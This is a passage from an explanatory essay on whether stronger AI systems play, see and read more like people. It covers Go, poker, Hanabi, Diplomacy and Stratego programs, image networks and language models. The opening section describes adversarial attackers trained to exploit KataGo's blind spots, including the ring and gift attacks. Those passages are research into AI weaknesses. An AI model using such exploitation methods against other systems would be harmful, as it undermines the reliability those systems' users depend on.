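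The vision transformer was a test of Wu's explanation because it isn't restricted to passing messages between neighbours. If that restriction were the only cause, the transformer should have avoided the fault. The researchers trained one by self-play to about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer searched 512 simulations. So the fault isn't limited to convolutional networks. This result doesn't rule out the other half of Wu's explanation, that large rings are too rare in the training games. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because it gives a program little incentive to explore blind spots that its only opponent shares.

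Most of the new attacks used rings. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, Gwern asked whether some of them worked instead by delaying the disaster beyond the point that the program's search could reach. KataGo's developer replied that the attack on the vision transformer and the new attack after the nine rounds both still targeted a ring.

The "gift" attack was the exception. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a map of the moves the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule. A strong player who thought the move made no sense would have been right. Pelrine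 won this way by hand against the raw network. But according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that publishes the games, the attack requires more precision as KataGo searches more, and people find it hard to learn.

### Did more scale remove the weakness?

Part of Claim C is that more training will remove a superhuman program's inhuman faults. Ordinary training did not remove KataGo's fault with rings. The first version of KataGo to beat ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero had used about 513 days of computation on one standard graphics processor. The version that lost every game to the attacker when it played without search had used more than 15,000, about thirty times as much. The extra training games had made KataGo much stronger against normal opponents but contained too few rings for it to learn about them.

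Changing a few tenths of a percent of the games then did more in two months than the earlier increase had done in years. The training games had lacked a kind of position that more games of the usual sort would have supplied only very slowly. This fits the theory Gwern described, that superficial solutions lose out once the data are varied enough to expose them. A self-taught program makes its own data, so playing millions more games doesn't guarantee more variety.

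Wu's team had used the same remedy for a famously difficult Go problem. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how KataGo trained by playing itself from positions in the problem and in people's attempts to solve it. People had to choose these starting positions, but KataGo was not given their views on the best moves. The post lists large fights and unusual shapes as blind spots of modern programs.

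Nobody has properly tested whether the size of the network affects the weakness. Tseng and colleagues concede that a much deeper vision transformer might not have it. Some odd misjudgements seem to fade as KataGo develops. Around January 2021, a Go player who kept track of its errors noticed that it had begun to evaluate correctly a strange position in which two groups keep each other alive. Until then it had counted one of them as dead. KataGo may have reached that position in training without help, or its developers may have added a similar one.

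By 2026 the well-known ring attack no longer seemed to work. Morse, the Go teacher, told Lantz that the most obvious tricks were "sort of patched", and that anyone who tried the ring attack on the current KataGo would fail. Shin Jin-seo didn't use it in his match that year. Based on his experience with the program, Morse still believes that many other exploitable patterns exist, most of them harder for people to understand than a ring. Researchers don't seem to have published a test of a new attacker trained against a 2026 version, and the attackers that succeeded in 2023 and 2024 were always new ones.

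Players also continue to find smaller errors. In commentaries on his own games, Shin Jin-seo has sometimes called a move that KataGo recommends a mistake. Members of an online group for computer Go collect positions that KataGo misreads, usually complicated fights over whether a group of stones lives, so that its developers can train it on them. Strong players' disagreements with KataGo have become a practical way to find its faults, but someone still has to check each case because the player is often wrong.

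Morse also thinks that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. His estimate assumes a perfect opponent who doesn't know KataGo's weaknesses. The attacker that beat KataGo in 2022 was far from perfect, but it targeted those weaknesses.

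## Poker, Diplomacy, Hanabi and Stratego

In Go and chess, a perfect player can ignore its opponent's habits, because every position has a single value. But poker and Stratego players hide information from each other, Hanabi players are all on the same side, and Diplomacy players form and break alliances. Programs have learned all four of these games by self-play, so their play can show how much the tendency towards human moves depends on the kind of game.

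### A poker habit dropped and another kept

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player holds two private cards and shares five more that the dealer reveals in stages. Before the first of four betting rounds, two players must place fixed bets, the small blind and the big blind, which is twice as large. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that learned the six-player game without using any hands played by humans.

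Pluribus began by playing at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, the training procedure reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much more or less each alternative would have won. It added up these differences to get each action's "regret", and made actions with higher regret more likely. Training took eight days on a single server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. During real games, Pluribus also searches for a better strategy for the current situation.

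Early in training, Pluribus experimented with limping, which means calling the big blind in the opening round instead of folding or raising. Conventional wisdom holds that limping is a mistake for everyone except the player in the small blind, who has already put in half the bet. Pluribus gradually stopped limping as training continued, in line with that advice.

Pluribus makes "donk bets" far more often than professionals do. In a donk bet, a player ends one round by calling and then opens the next with a bet. Most human players avoid this because they see it as a weak move, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers developed Pluribus. The same training therefore removed one habit that experts reject and left another, which counts against claim C unless the donk bet is an error that further training would have removed.

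The matches give some reason to doubt that it is a serious error. All the human players had won more than $1 million at poker.

| Format | Hands | Pluribus's winnings per 1,000 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 big blinds | 25 |
| One professional, five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32 big blinds | 15 |

These figures are corrected for luck. Both results are about two standard errors above zero, so Pluribus was probably the stronger player, but its exact lead is uncertain. In the first format, players kept the same alias for 12 days, so the professionals had time to learn each opponent's habits and to notice if Pluribus's donk bets were a large weakness. Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady over that time. Still, a program can win overall despite a few bad habits, and nobody reported how much Pluribus would have won without donk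 bets.

### Why the frequency of a move matters

A single move in poker often can't be judged right or wrong on its own. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100 on the last round, holding either a certain winner or a worthless hand. An opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200. If a third of these bets are bluffs, calling wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest, so it gains nothing on average. If the player never bluffs, the opponent can always fold, and the strong hands earn no more than the pot. If half the bets are bluffs, the opponent gains $50 on average by calling.

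The same bluff can be part of perfect play at one frequency and lose money at another. Similarly, professionals might be right that donk betting is bad the way they do it, even if Pluribus is right to do it often, because Pluribus chooses different hands for it. An expert can't tell from a single hand whether the bet is a mistake.

Move-matching accuracy also becomes harder to interpret. If perfect play with some hand means betting 60% of the time and checking 40%, two perfect players who randomise independently will choose the same action only 52% of the time. Always betting would make them match, but it would also make them predictable.

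Darren Elias, one of the professionals who played Pluribus, thought its main strength was its ability to mix its actions in this way. In a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, he called it "the same thing that humans try to do", but said most people can't randomise perfectly and consistently. On his account, Pluribus plays the way human experts aim to play but does it better, so its concepts would be human-like even though its moves still differ from a human's.

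### When two perfect players fail together

Two drivers meet on a narrow road in a country without traffic laws. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each gets the payoff shown below.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

Driving on the left works perfectly where everyone else does it, and so does driving on the right. But two drivers following different local rules would crash if they met on the same road, and more practice at home wouldn't help either of them. Neither convention is more human than the other, except that people in a particular place happen to use it.

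Hanabi is a card game full of such choices. Players work together to build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They can see everyone's cards but their own, so they depend on hints, which the rules tightly limit. Partners can work around these limits by giving a hint a second meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. Hinting "red" would work just as well if both players knew the convention.

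Programs that train with copies of themselves can score almost perfectly in Hanabi. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 24.65 out of 25 in the two-player game, with a perfect score in 78% of games, and an average of 24.86 with three players. In these games, every player was the same program. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), a paper on cooperative games of this kind, explains that many different pairs of strategies can reach the best possible score and still be incompatible with each other. Researchers therefore also measure cross-play, the score when programs from separate training runs play together.

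### Other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a way to train programs for partners they have never met. They illustrate it with two strangers who must each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The nine look identical, so a player has no reason to choose one over another.

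| Training method | Score with its training partner | Average score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.0 | About 0.11 |
| Other-play | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers because choosing it earns the most when the partner has settled on it too. A partner trained separately has probably settled on a different one. Only the 0.9 lever stands out from the others, but ordinary self-play would never choose it.

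Self-play looks for the strategies π¹ and π² with the highest expected score *J*(π¹, π²). Other-play instead maximises the average of

*J*(π¹, φ(π²))

over all the relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so the training procedure shuffles them separately for each player in every game. A hint that one player gives as "blue" might reach the other as "green", and it can no longer carry a private meaning that depends on the colour's name. Hints based on real features of the cards still work.

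Hu and colleagues found that other-play programs scored higher than self-play programs when they met independently trained partners. In preliminary tests, they also scored higher with human partners than the best self-play programs of the time. Because other-play didn't require any human data, this result is some of the best evidence that good training can remove inhuman habits. But the researchers had to change the training goal, and the lever game shows that this change can lower a program's score when it plays with a copy of itself.

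Removing arbitrary choices also doesn't guarantee that a program will find the conventions people use. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), programs trained with other-play tend to hint a card's number to mean that it is safe to play, and the partner often plays it without knowing its colour. A convention based on colour hints is also possible, but the researchers found it hard to produce and had to add a reward of 0.25 for each colour hint. People who prefer colour hints would still have to adapt to the program.

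### Alliances in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. An army usually needs support from another army to take a defended province. That support may come from another player's army, but it counts only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

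Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. They first tested it on a two-player variant, France against Austria, where there is no one to ally with. DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged 78% after a correction for luck. However, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA scored over 90% against it, much as the attackers did against KataGo.

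In seven-player Diplomacy, one copy of a program played against six copies of another, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, learned from human games. HumanDNVI-NPU started from networks trained on human games, improved by self-play, and kept using the human-trained network to suggest moves during training.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single program |
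|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | HumanDNVI-NPU | 0.5% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% |

Whichever program was alone usually did badly, even when the other six came from the same training method with a different random start. Each run seems to have developed its own way of cooperating, so the trouble isn't simply that DORA was weak or that human conventions are especially hard to learn. Two runs of AlphaZero that preferred different chess openings could play each other without either being at a disadvantage, unlike two runs of DORA.

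In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained their next program, Diplodocus, with a penalty for departing from human play, extending the formula by Jacob and colleagues. During its search, Diplodocus assumes that the other players vary in how closely they follow human habits. After the first turn, it chooses its own orders with a very small penalty, so it can depart from human play while expecting roughly human responses.

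Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. DORA also played, as did BRBot, which had learned the best reply to a program that imitates humans. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was.

| Program | Games | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (stronger pull towards human play in training) | 50 | 27% | 1 |
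| Diplodocus-Low (weaker pull) | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so Diplodocus was not clearly better than the best people, or even than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much more certain. DORA's inhuman conventions hurt its results a great deal, but it still got close to an equal share of the score. Diplodocus also did best among a mixed group of programs, where its two versions averaged 28% and 29% and DORA averaged 13%. Three expert players judged tournament games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three wanted one as an ally.

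Bakhtin and colleagues also measured move-matching accuracy during training, using about 630 human games. DORA and DNVI both moved away from human play as training went on. DNVI is the more informative case because it started from networks trained on human games, though it had no penalty for departing from human play. Diplodocus-High, which had such a penalty, improved its score greatly against human-like programs while its accuracy remained high, but the penalty was meant partly to keep its accuracy high.

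This is the opposite of what happened to Leela and AlphaGo Zero, whose agreement with people rose as they trained. It is a counterexample to the idea that self-play generally leads towards human play, but not quite to the idea that *stronger* programs are more human-like. A program's strength in seven-player Diplomacy depends on the other players, and the programs with human habits were stronger in games with people.

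### Bluffing in Stratego

Stratego has two opposing players and far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the opponent's Flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em.

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play and chose its moves without search. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a bluff in which it chased a Colonel with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were its strongest. The human opponent tried to ambush the Scout with a Spy and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash gave up a Major and a Colonel to find out where its opponent's best pieces were, and went on to win. A good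 human player would recognise both ideas. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, said the program's level had surprised him.

In Stratego, DeepNash won 84% of its counted games on the website Gravon and reached the site's all-time top three. Sokota and colleagues argue that these results overstated its strength because most serious players had left Gravon by then, and those who remained didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players who faced it.

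Their own program, Ataraxos, is much stronger, and its training cost less than $8,000. In 2025 it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Players who saw Ataraxos described a style unlike that of top humans:

- **Set-ups.** It puts valuable pieces near the front more often, and more often hides its Flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. Its arrangements are also less predictable.
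- **Bluffs.** It uses some bluffs less than people do, but makes others that they consider far too risky.
- **Behaviour when losing.** It stalls and pesters its opponent to slow the game down, which some players consider rude.
- **Luck.** It seems to have the right piece in the right place, and its gambles seem to keep paying off.

Ataraxos probably seems lucky to its opponents because it conceals information well. Its unusual set-ups are harder to dismiss as a mere impression, because experts had a definite opinion about corner Flags and Ataraxos, the strongest known player, goes against it. But it surrounds its Flag with Bombs about two-thirds of the time, as people often do.

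The published descriptions of DeepNash and Ataraxos don't establish whether Stratego programs become less human as they improve. DeepNash's published bluffs look familiar and Ataraxos's style does not, but the two research groups chose different things to describe, and neither reported how often its program's moves matched those of people. The games do show that a program can play very strongly in a style that looks inhuman, with no obvious disadvantage. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reported a similar level of success in another two-player game with hidden information, where the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

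Ataraxos's search includes a penalty for moving away from its own network's policy. With the penalty, search raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218. Without it, search lowered the rating to 1733, because it exploited quirks of the network that other opponents didn't share.

### Which features of a game matter

The number of players doesn't determine whether self-play leads towards human play. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, while Hanabi programs can fail with one unfamiliar partner. Poker players have little opportunity to help one another, so a good poker strategy doesn't depend on anyone else's cooperation. Brown and Sandholm point out that games with more than two players don't always allow such a strategy, even when there are no partners. For example, if several people choose points on a ring and each wants to be as far from the others as possible, they can space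 themselves perfectly in infinitely many ways. If each person aims for a different arrangement, they will end up badly spaced.

Self-play most reliably leads programs to play like people when a bad move loses against any competent opponent and people have had enough experience to learn this. Limping in poker seems to be such a move, like leaving a queen to be captured in chess. Hidden information doesn't remove this tendency, but it makes how often a player chooses each move important, and people find the right frequencies hard to judge and harder to follow. A stronger program may therefore agree with experts about which moves are bad and still play quite differently from them.

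When success depends on a partner's habits, self-play does not favor human habits over others. Training with people, or with programs that behave like them, does favor human habits, because a program must learn to work with them to do well. Claim C is therefore half right for cooperative games. A Hanabi program with strange conventions can improve as a partner for people, but self-play may never expose this weakness, because the program could already play perfectly with copies of itself.

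## Image and language models

The idea that better networks become more human-like came from models that recognise pictures and write text. Unlike AlphaZero, these models learn from human writing and from photographs that people took and usually labelled, so they should resemble people to some extent. A more informative test is whether the resemblance grows as networks get larger and train on more data, and whether it keeps growing once they are better than people at the task.

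### Mistakes on distorted pictures

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 image networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. Some sets added blur, noise or rotation, and others contained only sketches or silhouettes. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. The short display made the comparison fairer to the networks, which process a picture in one pass and can't look again. Several people saw the same pictures as the networks, so the researchers could calculate error consistency, which measures shared mistakes beyond chance.

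| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 1 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M version | 14 million | 65% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL version | 940 million | 68% | 0.211 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |

The three ResNet-50 networks have much the same design but differ in training method as well as data. Their accuracy rose with the number of training pictures, while error consistency rose and then fell most of the way back. Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 networks and far more accurate than the people, yet its mistakes were hardly more human-like than those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Across all 52 networks, training on a large dataset was associated with more human-like mistakes, but there were some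 very large exceptions.

The average also combines two different patterns. On five of the 17 sets, people were more accurate than the networks, and a network's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly. On the other twelve, networks had overtaken people, and the more accurate networks did not make more human-like mistakes. This seems to show claim A holding and claim B failing, but the difference could come from the kind of picture rather than from whether people or networks were more accurate. The five sets were sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures with a misleading texture, so networks had to rely mostly on shape.

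CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text from the web, made the most human-like mistakes. The amount of data can't fully explain this, because Noisy Student had nearly as much. Geirhos and colleagues also used CLIP to relabel the 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet, the standard training set, and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it was no more human-like than an ordinary ResNet-50. Learning from captions wasn't enough, since a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did poorly. The advantage seems to have come from combining captions with a newer design, the transformer.

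Networks mostly shared mistakes with each other, and the training pictures affected this more than the design did. On sketches, error consistency was 0.74 for two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures, and 0.44 for two networks of the same design trained on different pictures. On outlines, the figures were 0.68 and 0.10. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that networks learn the same shortcuts from the same data. If so, two networks can resemble each other closely without either learning the structure that people see.

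### Shape and texture

A picture can combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. People score 96%. Most networks score between 20% and 30%, so they answer "elephant" more often than "cat" for a picture like this.

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) describes a much larger network, ViT-22B, which was trained on about 4 billion images. One version reached a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a network at the time. Another version set the record for error consistency with people, and a third was the most accurate on distorted images. The three versions differed in the image resolution used in their final training, so even small changes can favour one measure of human-likeness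 over another.

ViT-22B did badly on a test of perceptual similarity, which measures how well a network's internal representations match people's judgements about which pictures look alike. It scored 64.9, lower than every earlier network in the comparison and not much higher than the 62.3 it scored before any training. Earlier research had found that the most accurate networks tend to do worse on this test, and ViT-22B, the most accurate network in the comparison, fit that trend. The same increase in scale that led the network to use more human-like cues also made its representation of similarity less human-like.

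A stronger shape bias doesn't always make a network's mistakes more like people's. In their 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues compared four networks on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Error consistency with people rose from 0.066 for the network with the weakest shape bias (20.5%) to 0.195 for the one with the strongest (81.4%). But *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that further training on altered pictures increased a ResNet's shape bias and made its errors less like those of people. Networks trained to resist deliberate tampering also relied more on shape the more of this training they had. Yet turning a picture by 90 degrees, which gives people little trouble, caused a 50% drop in their accuracy.

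### Which parts of a picture matter

A person and a network can give the same answer for different reasons, so *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the parts of a picture that people and 84 networks rely on. The human data came from online games in which a player uncovers the parts that should help a partner recognise the picture. For the networks, the researchers calculated how strongly each pixel affected the answer. They correlated the human and network maps of important areas and divided the result by the agreement among people, so 100% would mean that a network's map resembled people's maps as closely as those resembled each other.

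The network DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%, and more accurate networks generally scored lower. The most accurate, ConvNext, recognised 85.8% of the ImageNet pictures but scored only 22%, the same as a network that recognised 63%. Many networks gave weight to the background, while people concentrated on telling details such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel. A single average human map, which mostly marked the centre, did at least as well as half of the networks when used for every picture.

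Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off in a timed experiment. They showed 199 people pictures with only some of the important parts visible and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. People's accuracy rose as more parts became visible, and the network that matched this rise most closely was again one that recognised only 63% of ImageNet pictures.

They also trained networks with a "neural harmonizer", which adds a penalty when the network relies on different parts of a picture than people do. For one vision transformer, this raised the alignment score from 28.7% to 72.6% and improved accuracy by 4%. An inhuman habit was limiting this network's accuracy, as claim C would predict. However, ordinary training for accuracy had not removed the habit, and to remove it the researchers used human data on nearly 200,000 pictures. They didn't test the method on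 the largest networks of the time.

Results from brain recordings are also mixed. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, Linsley and colleagues (2023) found that as networks became more accurate, they became worse at predicting activity in a brain area that recognises objects. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) found that networks' behaviour kept becoming more human-like with scale, but their match to brain activity levelled off.

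The conflict between Fel and colleagues' result and ViT-22B's record shape bias may come partly from the data. Most of the 84 networks learned only from ImageNet. Fel and colleagues suggest that recent networks may gain accuracy there by exploiting quirks of the dataset, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of animal. ViT-22B learned from 4 billion varied pictures, where many of these quirks should no longer help. On this account, more varied data can make networks more human-like, even though raising accuracy further on the same data makes them less so. The two studies also measured different things, so both trends could hold for the same network.

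### Reading like a person

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Its surprisal at a word is

−log₂ P(word | earlier words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/16 has one of 4 bits. People read unexpected words more slowly, so a model whose word probabilities match people's expectations should help predict how long they spend on each word.

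*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested this with 17 models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The study used reading times from 181 people who read short stories and eye movements from 10 people who read newspaper editorials. It first predicted the times from simple facts such as a word's length and its position in the sentence, then measured how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction. In every family, the larger the model, the less its surprisal improved the prediction, although larger models were better at predicting the text itself.

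The larger models' errors came mostly from surprisal that was too low for certain words, most clearly names. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to one, so the surprisal is close to zero. People still slow down at names, perhaps because a name brings so many associations to mind. Surprisal was also too low for other nouns and for adjectives. For these words, the largest models' surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest models', so they gave the words more than four times the probability. Oh and Schuler attribute this to memorisation and to knowledge from far more text than anyone could read.

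Earlier studies of much smaller models had found the opposite trend, that better models fitted reading times more closely. A follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), found a pattern that fits both results. It varied model size and the amount of training text. Most models of contemporary size fitted human reading best after about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and less well with further training. Even GPT-2, an early model, was trained well past that point, on an estimated 15 billion tokens.

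The rise and fall resembles Olah's conjecture about image networks, even though the language models were trained only to predict human writing. Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even GPT-2 appears to predict the next token better than people do. The decline may therefore have begun around when models overtook people, but Oh and Schuler didn't measure how well their readers could predict the text. Developers now also train language models on conversations and reasoning problems after training them on text, which could change the results in either direction.

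Reasoning errors followed a similar course. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested language models on questions designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For example, if a lamp and a bulb cost $22 together, and the lamp costs $20 more than the bulb, how much does the bulb cost? Many people say $2, but the right answer is $1. As early language models grew, they gave the tempting answer more often, but the ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly.

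On questions that tempt people into a wrong answer, models of intermediate ability make human-like mistakes most often. Very weak models can't parse the question well enough to be misled by it, and strong models avoid the mistake. Strong models would therefore score as less human on a measure that counts matches with typical people's answers, even though a careful person would agree with them.

### Where the models of 2026 stand

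Recent reasoning models still tend to get the same problems wrong as people do. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested both on 160 problems that involve finding the most plausible explanation. People answered 78.8% correctly on average. They scored 84.6% on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% on problems that at least three-quarters got wrong. Across the problems, human and model accuracy had a correlation of 0.67 after controlling for question length.

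The study takes these shared errors as evidence that the models were reasoning rather than repeating memorised answers. That is plausible, but some of the problems may be ambiguous, which would make any two competent reasoners appear to share a weakness. People did slightly worse than chance on the problems that the model DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, which could mean that there were reasonable objections to the official answers.

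When there is no single right answer, the models are less like people. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people's judgements in published psychology experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments, and both remained far below the human ceiling. People's judgements were graded and varied, while the models were too confident and their answers too similar. *CogGym* argues that a better model from another company would probably not close this gap, because the two models share the problem.

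*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found the same lack of variety in survey answers. When researchers reworded a question about values, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time. One model did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight did so every time. Reversing the order of the options in a question about interest in politics lowered the share of people who chose one answer by 4.4 percentage points. The reversal made almost no difference to three of the models, but it changed the share for a Mistral model by 10.6 points.

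Always giving the most typical answer is inhuman in a different way from making strange mistakes. A model that does this may match any one person fairly often, as Maia does in chess, but a thousand copies of it would imitate a thousand people poorly because they would lack the variation among people. Greater accuracy wouldn't necessarily reproduce that variation.

In vision, the best current models can outperform people and still have different strengths from them. *FlowBench* (2026) contains spatial questions about scenes in which something moves.

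| | Which object is closer, or to the left | Whether objects are within a set distance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.2% | 71.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 89.5% | 80.6% |

People and models were both less accurate on the questions about set distances, but people's accuracy dropped nearly twice as much. When a movement changed which object was nearer, people were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement. The people and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. The models' lead was largest where people were weakest, as one would expect if the models were improving without acquiring human limits.

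Models that combine vision with language may inherit inhuman errors from their image networks. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested such models on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Their errors resembled one another's and those of the image networks inside them. Adding a language model trained on human writing therefore did not by itself replace the image network's pattern of errors.

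### Failures on tasks that people find easy

When a Go program plays a strange move, perhaps nobody knows whether it is a mistake. Benchmark questions for image and language models have known answers, so a model that fails a question nearly everyone gets right has room to improve. It is not yet known whether better models stop making these mistakes.

ARC-AGI-3 tests players on small interactive environments whose rules they have to work out. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Within eight months, this failure, which had set models apart from people, had largely disappeared. The difference between the two scores shows that part of the gain depended on the software around the model. Neither score can show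 whether the model solved the environments the way people do.

Other simple failures persist but are less obvious. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that are easy for people. The best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently. A model with an independent 3% chance of failing on each attempt would answer 86% of questions correctly five times in a row. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, its score would stay at 97% however often it tried. So at least some of these failures must be intermittent, which makes them easy to miss in a test that asks each question only once.

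*EarthRecord* (2026) tests AI agents on changes in four decades of satellite images. Each model attempted 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and inconsistent on 13. If its wrong answers had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have failed all three attempts on fewer than one question. Weaker models were mostly less consistent, and GPT-6 Luna gave mixed results on 100 questions. The study's figures don't show how people would do on the same questions, so the 20 questions that Opus always got wrong could be hard for everyone, or the answer key could be wrong.

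The difference between occasional and persistent errors matters for claim C. More attempts and a majority vote can remove occasional errors. A persistent error is more like KataGo's errors with rings of stones, where adding the missing positions to the training helped far more than searching longer.

### Gwern's explanation and proposal

Gwern returned to these problems in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay he began in April 2024 and later revised. He asks why networks with so much knowledge still make mistakes that no person would, while people remember very little but understand new situations well. He argues that current training favours memorisation too much.

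Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, each of which reduces its errors. According to the essay, the network quickly settles on the nearest solution that works, which is usually a mixture of memorised examples and statistical shortcuts. This mixture does well on ordinary test questions, which resemble the training data, but fails on unusual ones because the network never learned the underlying rule. More data and parameters extend and refine the mixture instead of replacing it. This account fits well with the finding that larger language models read less like people because they have learned too many names.

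Gwern compares language models to people with extraordinary memories. One such person, Solomon Shereshevsky, could remember exactly how a face had looked but had trouble recognising it when it changed. Gwern thinks forgetting details may be part of what lets most people learn general rules.

The essay also draws on a theory about adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The theory treats a network as dividing inputs into regions with straight boundaries. The true boundaries are curved, so a network with too few parameters leaves many places where a small change puts an input in the wrong region. Gwern takes the theory to imply that networks for ImageNet would need at least 100 times more parameters to avoid this, and that a model like GPT-3 might need around 100 trillion. If developers also increased the training data in proportion, as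 standard practice requires, training would be impossibly expensive.

Gwern therefore proposes training a very large network on very little data. The network would have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, and the data would be about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied and hard to memorise as possible. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, would rise and fall in cycles. Large steps would throw the network out of its current solution (the "catapulting" of the title), and small steps would let it settle into a better one. Other pressures would make it less likely to store details. Gwern expects such a network to look like a failure for most of its training.

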